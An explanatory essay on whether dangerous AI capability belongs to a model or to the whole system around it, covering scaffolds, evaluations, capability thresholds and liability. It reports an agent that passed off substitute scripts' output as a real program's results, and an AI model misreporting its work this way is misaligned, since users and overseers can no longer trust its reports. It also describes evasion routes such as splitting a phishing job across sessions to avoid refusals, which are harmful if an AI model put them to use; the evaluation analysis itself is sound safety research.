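# Attributing dangerous AI capability to the model or to the whole system with its tools

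## Model, tool and system: the terms and the question

An AI agent is a computer program in which a trained model works through a task over many steps and uses other software to do it. Agents write and run code, search the web, operate office software and look for security holes in other programs. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused. Governments and AI companies manage the danger by testing what an AI can do and setting levels of ability at which extra precautions begin, and courts decide who pays when something goes wrong. Each of these measures must apply either to the trained model alone or to the whole combination of model, software and settings that someone runs. Their abilities can differ, because a model that fails at a task by itself may succeed once it has a browser, a code interpreter and a program directing its steps.

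### The parts of an agent

Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, sells an agent called Claude Cowork. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a user asking the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, assigns a category and enters the expense in the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent can stop, ask the traveller whether it may fetch the expense policy from the employer's shared drive, and continue once it has the rules.

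A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. Training produces its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a model on its own as something that answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. It can output a request to use a tool, but another program has to carry it out.

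That other program is the scaffold. It prompts the model, runs the model's tool calls, stores its notes and directs its steps. In the receipts example, the scaffold feeds in each photo, passes the model's entries to the expense software, puts the rejection notice into the next prompt and repeats the process until the job is done. It can also hold standing rules, such as flagging anything over a hundred dollars. A tool is software or equipment outside the model that the model can call, like the expense system or the shared drive. Anthropic notes that without tools, Claude could read the receipt but not file it.

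An agent has three less visible parts. The inference budget is the computing paid for while the model runs, and a bigger budget allows longer reasoning or more attempts. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Safeguards are measures that stop harmful use: refusals that the developer trains into the model, and filters or approval steps around it. The interface is what the user sees and types into.

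A system is the model, its tools and any other components together, as someone runs them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a model and a system with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

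The vocabulary is not settled, and many engineers call the scaffold a harness. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but acknowledges that in some products "harness" means everything except the model. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both of Hugging Face's terms. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, websites and databases in which an agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent).

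| Part | Where it comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's training run | The developer, and anyone else with a copy |
| Scaffold | The developer, or a firm building on the model | Its author, and often the customer through settings |
| Tools | Mostly other software firms | The tool's owner; the user or provider chooses which to connect |
| Inference budget | Computing bought or rented for the task | Whoever pays, within the provider's limits |
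| Safeguards | Training, plus filters and approval steps added later | The developer for the model, the system's provider for the rest |
| Interface | The system's provider | The provider |

In some products one company controls nearly every row of the table. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes the scaffold and can see how customers use it. More often there is an integrator, a firm or person who builds a system on a model that someone else trained. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and finds that almost all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. For example, the business software company HubSpot offers an agent builder, Breeze, that runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot controls how the steps fit together, its business customers fill in the templates and decide which actions need approval, and neither fully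 sees what the other has contributed. In nine of the 30 products, the customer can also choose whose model to use.

Individual users also have some control over what the system can do. In Anthropic's own applications, the user can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or not run at all, so two people with the same subscription may be running systems that can do quite different things.

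Safeguards alone can turn one model into two systems. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5 rerouted requests in under 5% of sessions on average. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these include certain requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

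### Elicited and supplied capability

When a tool raises a model's performance, the improvement can come from work the tool does or from work the tool helps the model do. Suppose a model gets the product of 4,817 and 362 wrong when it has to answer at once. With a calculator, the model enters the two numbers and copies back 1,743,754. With only a notepad, a tool that stores what the model writes and shows it again, the model writes down the partial products 1,445,100, 289,020 and 9,634, adds them, and gets the same answer.

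A test that records only the final answer gives both systems full marks, even though the two tools contributed different things. The calculator did the multiplication itself, and would have done it for anyone who pressed the keys. Capability that comes from the tool in this way is called supplied capability. The notepad only gave the model room to use a method it had already learned in training. This is elicited capability, which is latent in the model until a tool brings it out.

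In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a real version of the notepad, a "think" tool that only provides a place to write down reasoning between other steps. Anthropic tested it in simulated customer-service conversations in which the model had to follow company policy and operate a database. On airline cases, the share of tasks completed on a single try rose from 37.0% to 57.0%. The tool accounts for only part of that gain, because the best result also used a prompt with examples of how to reason about such requests, and the tool without that prompt did less well. Retail cases give a cleaner comparison because the tool was used without such a prompt. The score rose from 78.3% to 81.2%, a small gain that did not come from outside information or coaching.

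Anthropic has since advised developers to use the model's built-in extended reasoning instead in most cases. The model now does a job that the scaffold used to do, so the border between them should not be treated as fixed.

Most tools that matter for safety fall somewhere between the calculator and the notepad. A search engine supplies facts, but the model has to choose the query and recognise a useful result. Even the calculator needs a user who can turn a word problem into a sum. One rough way to separate the contributions is to give the same tool to a weak model and a strong one. If both gain equally, the gain comes from the tool; if only the strong model gains, a good part of the gain comes from abilities already in its weights. Goemans and colleagues report a pattern of the second kind. Extra computing at the time of use did little for earlier models but began to help after developers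 trained models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. They also argue that elaborate scaffolds can add more capability as the underlying model improves.

Testers use "elicitation" to mean trying to get a model to show its best performance. One company's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists further training on the tested skill, better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and connection to whichever tools will maximise the score. The last method mixes the model's own ability with what the tools add, so a tester who connects a calculator to elicit a model's mathematical ability is also measuring the calculator.

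Liu cites a result that shows how much the system around a model can affect its performance. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old by then, solved 48.1% of the problems in a standard programming test when it answered directly. In a loop that let it work in repeated steps, it solved 95.1%, more than its successor GPT-4 solved without a loop. Liu concludes that evaluations should treat the model and harness as a unit, together with their tools, permissions and memory. People disagree about whether a dangerous ability can still belong to the model in any sense. The programming result does not settle this, because the loop could have supplied a skill the model lacked or let it use one it already had.

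### Three things that need an object

An evaluation result is the outcome of testing what an AI can do. People usually report it under a model's name, although nobody can run a model without at least a prompt and some way of collecting its output. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited as a claim about one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) adds that a developer's own result is a lower bound, because other people may later elicit more capability from the same weights.

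A risk threshold is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers some action when an AI crosses it. A capability threshold is a risk threshold stated as a level of dangerous ability at which a company or a law requires added safeguards or duties. The threshold can apply to something other than what was tested. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that "Mythos-class models" had reached a threshold where they present significant risks. That statement is about a class of models that includes both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though their safeguards differ.

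Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Unlike the other two, it always falls on a person or a company. A claimant still has to point to a defect or carelessness in the model, the scaffold, a tool or a permission setting, and that choice largely determines which company has to respond.

These three can fall to different companies within a single product. Comet, a web browser from Perplexity, carries out tasks on websites with very little human involvement. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, so outsiders who want test results have to look at what the developers of the underlying models have released. Those developers also write the thresholds for catastrophic misuse, with their own models in mind. But Amazon, objecting that Comet did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site, sued Perplexity, the integrator that built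 the system.

Comet is not unusual in this. Only four of the 30 products in the Index had a published safety report on the agent rather than the model inside it. A buyer who reads the model's report may assume its findings apply to the product, although no one has tested whether they do. Staufer and colleagues warn regulators about the same mistake.

### What depends on the choice

Training a leading model costs so much that only a small number of companies do it. A rule aimed at models therefore applies to few companies, and a regulator can find them before they release a model. Building a system on top of a model, however, is cheap. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% were at least experimenting with agents. Systems also change far more often than model weights do. An integrator can edit a prompt, connect another tool or loosen a permission and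 redeploy the same day, and the previous week's evaluation then no longer describes the system in use.

Counting the parties a rule must address favours model-level rules, but it ignores what happens after release. Weights are a file, and once a developer publishes them or a thief takes them, anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and with any scaffold. Scaffolds are even harder to contain. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company can keep its weights private, but the recipe for a scaffold spreads freely once it is known. They doubt that developers can foresee everything others will build, and suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model is capable of. A developer can try to answer that before release, though the answer goes out of date as scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper.

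System-level rules can account for those changes because they apply to the system people use. But most products built on leading models, such as language-learning apps and customer-service agents, do not advance what AI can do, and Goemans and colleagues see little use in holding their makers to the safety practices of a leading laboratory. They would reserve such duties for systems much more capable than the underlying model, such as a coding or cybersecurity agent, though they admit that these are hard to identify among so many providers. A rule for providers also does little about someone who builds a system privately and offers it to no one.

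A legislator can also regulate both. EU law has separate rules for models and for systems, and an agent typically falls under both sets. It contains a general-purpose model, and it usually counts as a system because it has an interface, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* This still leaves a gap if the developer tests the model without the integrator's tools and the integrator relies on that test.

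## Whether danger can be a property of a model

A developer that tests a model before release assumes that the findings will still hold when other people run the model in their own systems. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (March 2024) challenged that assumption in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether an AI is safe without first specifying the setting in which someone will use it.

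### The argument from missing context

Their main example is phishing, which means emailing people a link or attachment that steals their passwords or infects their computers. A typical phishing email mentions an urgent project deadline and asks the recipient to open a file, as many honest emails do. The file is what makes the email malicious, and the model that drafts the email never receives it.

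One argument against treating danger as a property of the model starts from the premise that whether a text does harm depends on how somebody uses it. A person misusing the model decides how much of that context to give the model. Without the context, the model cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it has to answer both or refuse both, and refusing both would mean refusing to write ordinary email. Defences against misuse therefore have to sit mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which have had a couple of decades to improve.

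None of this involves a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but a model that followed every rule would still write the email. They say that most of what an attacker would ask when developing a biological weapon concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could get accurate summaries from a model that is always truthful and add the misleading context afterwards.

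The third step is weaker than it looks, because refusing without context can still be worthwhile if it blocks little legitimate use. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, then withdrew the exception when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still consider it worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, since that harms legitimate use far less than a ban on writing emails would.

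Agents have also changed the second step. A chatbot asked for an email is given only that request. An agent that also builds the linked page, sends the message and collects the passwords has nearly the whole scheme in its context and could refuse on that basis. An attacker who writes the scaffold can get around this by splitting the job across separate sessions.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe accepted a number of their points but used the disputed phrase differently, to mean that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. In O'Keefe's view, other interventions belong in the system or in the setting where people use it, and blanket statements that exclude either kind of intervention are unhelpful.

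The two sides partly answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where the harm arises, and O'Keefe asks where somebody could usefully step in. They also agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to train models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they name memorised copyrighted text as another exception. The two sides still disagree about how common such exceptions are, and O'Keefe's call for careful judgement does not settle that. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) develops the mixed position by recommending a combination of limits on the training data, on the weights, and on the running system's inputs, outputs and actions, because each kind of limit fails in a different way.

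Engineers in older industries would mostly side with Narayanan and Kapoor. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally judge a product where it will be used. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail residents, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. The car industry's standard does have a procedure for analysing a part independently of its use, as a "safety element out of context". One of the three advised on a case involving an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual vehicle design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

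All of this concerns safety, meaning whether harm results, which is separate from ability. A model's skill at writing a persuasive email is the same whatever the attachment contains, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about safety and a dangerous ability could still belong to the model. They do want testers to track ability, but by building complete attack pipelines around models to learn what new things adversaries can do. They want outsiders to lead that work because a developer that built a strong hacking pipeline might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks.

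### Gains from outside the base model

Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define model-level governance as measures based on a model's capability profile, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or guarding the weights. These measures depend on the assumption that training compute and data mostly determine what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues call an improvement that comes from anything else a non-model gain, and they sort these gains by source.

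Inference gain comes from using more compute while the model runs. One recent technique has a model produce many candidate answers and repeatedly merge them into better ones. Using this technique, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

Systems gain comes from what people add after standard training, such as tools, a scaffold, a prompting scheme or further training for a narrow use. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by giving a model tools including a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. "Non-model" here means outside the base model rather than outside the weights, because further training changes the weights.

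Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers cannot get, such as a government's file of undisclosed software flaws, data on enhanced pathogens or classified weapons expertise. Goemans and colleagues offer these as possibilities, and say the gain is very hard to estimate because the assets are secret. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Asset gain is almost entirely supplied capability, inference gain is mostly elicited, and systems gain mixes the two.

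Goemans and colleagues name three ways in which model-level governance can break down. Their main concern is elicitation failure, in which a developer's tests no longer reveal abilities that other people will later bring out in use. A developer would have to anticipate systems like the complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. In mitigation failure, the developer finds the dangerous ability but struggles to contain it. Extra inference computing can contribute by bringing freely downloadable models, which attackers can run without filters, closer in ability to proprietary ones. The third, overhang cost, is the expected harm from an ability that the tests missed. It grows as models improve, because a missed ability to break into a power grid could do far more harm than a missed ability to write slightly better spam.

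Goemans and colleagues raise the obvious objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and many of the other well-known demonstrations ran on models at or near the frontier, so whoever controls the best models still controls the worst dangers. They accept that the most dangerous capabilities may remain at the frontier, but reply that more people can achieve a dangerous result as widely available abilities improve. They would keep model-level rules and add duties for system providers, companies, agents and cloud operators.

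The reply is convincing for dangers that require a fixed level of skill. If an older model in a good scaffold reaches that level, frontier models' lead does not help. The reply is less convincing where attackers compete with defenders, as in hacking, because the side with the better model may keep its advantage.

Coding tests give some support to both sides. SWE-bench Verified sets agents 500 real software problems and runs tests on their fixes. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares public submissions from 2023 to 2025 whose records identify the model. The median gap between best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points for the same model in different scaffolds, and 12.0 points for the same scaffold with different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the problems across nine scaffolds. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold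 differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and later revisions account for only part of the spread. But different teams built these entries with different amounts of effort, so the figures do not isolate the scaffold's effect.

Ndzomga's 2026 comparison of 33 scaffolds, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), gives the objection better support. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. A stable ranking helps in deciding which models to worry about first, but it is less useful for setting a threshold, which is an absolute level. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified of 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. If the threshold were 50%, a laboratory that used low effort would have cleared the model, while one that used high effort would have stopped it.

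### Dividing credit between parts that interact

Liu and colleagues also found that the better scaffold for one model can be the worse one for another. Agentless and a scaffold from the software firm EPAM swapped ranks when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. This makes it difficult to say how much of a result is due to the model. Suppose, for example, that a team has a strong model, a weak model and a set of tools it can attach to either, and measures how often each combination completes a dangerous task.

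| | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 5% |
| Strong model | 10% | 60% |

If the team replaces the strong model with the weak one, success falls from 60% to 5%, a loss of 55 points. If it keeps the strong model but removes the tools, success falls to 10%, a loss of 50 points. The two losses add up to 105 points, although the full system only scores 60. The strong model alone adds 10 points and the tools alone add 5, so the other 45 appear only when the two work together. Removing either part loses all 45, so the sum counts them twice.

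Epidemiologists face the same problem when they work out what share of a disease is due to each risk factor separately. The shares usually add up to more than 100%, because researchers can attribute the same heart attack to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol (Levine, 2006, *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*).

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the gains of a joint effort, avoids the double counting. It averages what each part adds across every possible order of adding the parts. If the strong model comes first, it adds 10 points and the tools then add 50. If the tools come first, they add 5 and the model then adds 55. The model's share is (10 + 55) / 2 = 32.5 points and the tools' share is (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5, for a total of 60. Each share equals what that part achieves alone plus half of the 45 points that require both.

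When parts interact, the division of credit depends on the rule someone chooses. Shapley's rule halves the 45, but somebody could instead divide it in proportion to what each part achieves alone, two to one, which would give the model 40 points in total and the tools 20. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a particular set of fairness conditions, for instance that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable parts receive equal amounts. None of those conditions concerns who could have prevented the harm, which a regulator might care about more.

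The geneticist Richard Lewontin went further in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin 2006), arguing that no numerical division makes sense when causes interact. Two men who both lay bricks can compare their work by counting bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin also warned that statistical methods for apportioning variation give results that hold only for the population studied. The invented example has a similar weakness. Suppose the weak model is replaced by one that also scores 0% without the tools but reaches 40% with them. The strong model's Shapley share then falls from 32.5 points to 15, even though the strong model, the tools and their joint score of 60% are unchanged.

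In real systems too, the credit a component gets depends on the rest of the system. Ming Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts and computed their Shapley values. With a small version of Meta's Llama model on questions that require combining several facts, tool use had by far the largest value, and an instruction to plan ahead had a negative one. With tools in place, adding a prompt for the model to evaluate its own steps lowered the small model's score and raised the score of a version nearly nine times larger, though Liu ran the larger model only once. Interactions between parts can also be weak. For the small model, adding up the parts' separate effects accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores.

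Engineers can use Shapley values without deciding who or what is to blame. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses them to rate the modules of an agent and reports that combining highly rated modules leads to predictable gains.

Someone trying to prevent harm may not need to divide the danger into shares. The losses of 55 and 50 points are both correct predictions of what would happen if one part became unavailable, and they need not add up. Levine argues similarly that a figure for preventable cases of disease has practical meaning only if someone can name an intervention that would remove the excess risk and leave everything else unchanged. That favours O'Keefe's question about where to intervene over a search for the part that the danger truly belongs to. In the example, keeping attackers from either the strong model or the tools would prevent most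 successes, so the choice depends on which is feasible. Compensation is different because the shares of a bill must add up to the total.

### Dangers that stay with the weights

A danger is closest to being a property of the model when it remains after the rest of the system changes. The clearest case is knowledge held in the weights, because a model that learned a dangerous procedure in training keeps it in every scaffold and copy. Developers can try to prevent this by keeping the material out of the training data. That achieves little if a search engine returns the same procedure, as Narayanan and Kapoor think is the case for information about pathogens. They think the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Experimenters can measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could find online. General skills such as reading code are also in the weights,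 but they may do little damage until someone adds tools, as with the strong model that managed only 10% alone.

A danger could also belong to the model if the behaviour behind it persists across systems. A model that deceived its users, or pursued aims nobody had given it, would not need a malicious person to hide the context. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to other failures. Whether a behaviour persists has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 safety test results and finds that the choice of scaffold by itself explains only about 0.5% of the variation. But the scaffold changed one DeepSeek model's result by as much as 47.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models' safety rankings also changed from one test to another. A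 developer therefore cannot assume from the small overall effect that a particular behaviour will carry over into a particular product.

Some dangers would not show up in any test of the model alone. The weights contain no information about what a phisher will attach to an email or what a government will add from its classified files. Goemans and colleagues also describe diffusion effects, which come from many AI systems operating and interacting at once. If agents throughout a financial market react to one another's trades, losses can compound even if each agent passed its own tests.

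## What an evaluation result describes, and what companies apply their thresholds to

Even when a developer wants to test the model alone, someone has to write the prompts, connect the tools, set the time limit and number of attempts, and grade the output. Developers publish the results in system cards, which describe the abilities and safeguards of a new release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one such test in enough detail to follow it from beginning to end.

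### How a test produces a score

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web, run code in a terminal and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. OpenAI tested its hacking ability on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or network to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag.

Testers first choose which weights to test, and these may differ from the weights customers get. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal gets the same score as a failed attempt. Developers therefore also train "helpful-only" versions that rarely refuse, and OpenAI used one in several of the agent's biology tests.

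For the hacking test, OpenAI put the model in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking programs, and connected it to a scaffold that could run commands. It reported results with the browser switched off because a model might otherwise look up solutions to public challenges, so the test left out a tool that every customer would have.

OpenAI then ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a challenge on 5% of single attempts has a 23% chance with five attempts, 46% with twelve and 92% with fifty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the methods developers reported in 2025 and found that Anthropic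 allowed five attempts in a virology test, OpenAI twelve in its hacking tests, and Google DeepMind between ten and fifty in its own hacking tests.

An evaluation can score a model on one attempt or over many, and the better measure depends on how easily an attacker can tell that an attempt worked. Someone attacking a server knows at once, so they can let the agent keep trying for hours. But a person following instructions for growing a virus may need weeks to discover that one step was wrong, so the single-attempt score is a better guide to how much the model would help them.

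A tester can also divide the same total working time into runs of different lengths. On machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind reported budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, but many short runs suit a model that quickly generates many ideas, while fewer long ones suit a model that can work on one problem for longer.

Finally, a result depends on the set of tasks. OpenAI had replaced many of its hacking challenges since testing its earlier models o3 and o4-mini, and models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower on the new set. It reran both models to compare them with ChatGPT agent under the same conditions, and all three performed about equally. This is a fair comparison of the three models without browsers, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the full product. OpenAI describes the scores as likely lower bounds because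 a better scaffold could raise them.

Leaving out the browser is easier to justify when the answers online would help only with the test. OpenAI calls it contamination when a model finds an answer online and scores high without the ability that the test was supposed to measure. This is an error for someone who wants to know what the model can work out by itself, but an attacker does not care where the answer came from. A published solution to a hacking exercise won't help anyone break into a real company, whereas a laboratory method from an obscure journal could help someone make a real pathogen. OpenAI left the browser on in its main biology tests and tried to remove leaked answers instead. After further removal, on a test of correcting laboratory protocols, o3's score with browsing was below the 43% that OpenAI had published earlier.

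### The same weights under different conditions

The most direct way to see how much the configuration matters is to hold the weights fixed and change something else. OpenAI did this with two simulated computer networks. The larger one imitated a small online retailer, and the model had to get from one machine to sensitive data in cloud storage. The smaller one had only two machines. In one condition, the model got the goal and a key to the first machine. In another, it also got a rough plan of attack, and in a third, it got part of the solution code. OpenAI ran 30 trials per condition on the retailer network and 16 on the smaller one.

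None of o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent solved either network unaided or with the plan, even when OpenAI counted the best of twelve attempts. With the partial code, all three solved both networks with high accuracy on a single attempt. Most of that improvement came from the code itself, because whoever wrote it had already done much of the hard part. The results with the plan are more informative. The models reliably found the retailer's login page and the credentials for it, but they could not find a way to run their own code on the server. They lacked the skill to exploit a weakness, and a better plan would not have given them that skill.

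Tools do not always help. In another test, OpenAI asked its models to reproduce ten AI research papers from scratch. Being able to browse the web did not improve their results, even though the papers' code was available online.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a comparison in which only the test software changed. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, some with images. Anthropic updated its version of the test so that newer models could use their extended reasoning and effort settings.

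| | Old version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The ranking of the two models reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and for its purpose they probably are not, since human experts averaged only 0.221. But a few points can matter when a score is close to a cut-off. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of two longer virology tasks, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable.

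SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was partway through testing ChatGPT agent for OpenAI when the product's behaviour apparently changed. The agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. On the affected questions, it scored below o3. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because SecureBio had selected only ten questions from each of two tests and had no control over the change. Still, a reader who saw only the product's name would not have known that the system being tested had changed.

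### Expressing the gain as training compute

A browser might raise a model's score on factual questions by ten points, while a better prompt raises its score on arithmetic by five. These two gains can't be compared directly. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

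The gain from an enhancement is the training compute an ordinary model would need to match the enhanced model's score, divided by the compute used to train the enhanced model. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit developers use to count training compute) scores 40%, and a similar model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 55%. If a browser raises the first model's score to 55%, the gain is a factor of ten.

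Davidson, Denain and colleagues applied this to published results instead of running new experiments. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. The thousandfold gain from specialised data that Goemans and colleagues cite comes from this paper.

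These figures describe the models of 2023, so they are now of historical interest. The measure also has limits. Each gain holds for one task, so the browser that gives a factor of ten on factual questions may give no gain in arithmetic. Two enhancements that each give a factor of five do not necessarily give 25 together, for the same reason that credit is hard to divide between a model and its tools. Where ordinary models have stopped improving with more compute, even a small improvement in score converts into an enormous factor. If a tool supplies something that no amount of training could, such as this morning's news or a secret password, the factor has no finite value.

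### Which attacker to test for

Because the score depends on all these settings, a tester needs a rule for choosing them. The tester could aim for the highest performance that anyone could get out of the weights. This would appeal to a developer about to publish a model's weights, who cannot take them back when someone invents a better scaffold. But no tester can know when they have reached the maximum, and longer runs and scaffold development and testing all cost money. Goemans and colleagues therefore regard the maximum as an increasingly elusive target.

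Goemans and colleagues prefer to ask instead what a particular actor could get out of the model, and they report that developers are increasingly asking this too. The question can be answered because the attacker's circumstances determine the evaluation's settings. A novice would have the commercial product and perhaps a lot of patience. OpenAI's analysis of biological attacks suggests that someone would need to keep probing its models for weeks or months. A government's hacking unit would build its own scaffold and could make thousands of attempts. Evaluators would overstate the danger from a novice if they tested with the government's scaffold, and understate the danger from the government if they tested through a chat window.

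In one exercise with a stated time limit, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The task was a harmless substitute for weapons work, and the exercise measured what the participants could do within the time limit.

But the developer has a good deal of discretion in choosing which attacker to name. A company that would prefer a low score can choose one with little money and no programming skill. Goemans and colleagues want the choice to be based on rigorous threat modelling, a systematic account of who might attack and how. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also expects signatories to match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers.

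Outsiders can check these choices only if the developer publishes them. The Future of Life Institute compared 2025 models and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported at least some of their elicitation methods, but it found no mention of any for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Even OpenAI's report on GPT-5 listed extra training, scaffolding and prompting without specifying which tests used which, so a reader could not reconstruct the configuration behind a particular score.

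### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice that help. According to Fortune (2025), the agent was the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk.

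A helpful-only version with browsing scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model at correcting laboratory protocols, but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It did no better than its predecessors on virology questions with images. SecureBio found that the agent performed at about o3's level, except that it did better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources.

In one comparison, SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent and o3 on ten very hard biology questions that required thorough literature searches. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. Another system as capable as o3 overall, but with different strengths, might also have beaten it on these questions.

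Two virologists spent about ten hours looking for dangerous uses of the agent. They found that it was better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in one request. But in another test it could not install a protein-design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the real program's results. Seven outside experts also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. They thought a beginner would still need laboratory skills and judgement.

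OpenAI treated the agent as High because the company's earlier models had already been close to the threshold and the agent was somewhat better. A company that compares each release only with the previous one can judge every improvement too small to matter and still end up well past the threshold. Treating a borderline release as High avoids this, but it makes the threshold less exact than its definition suggests.

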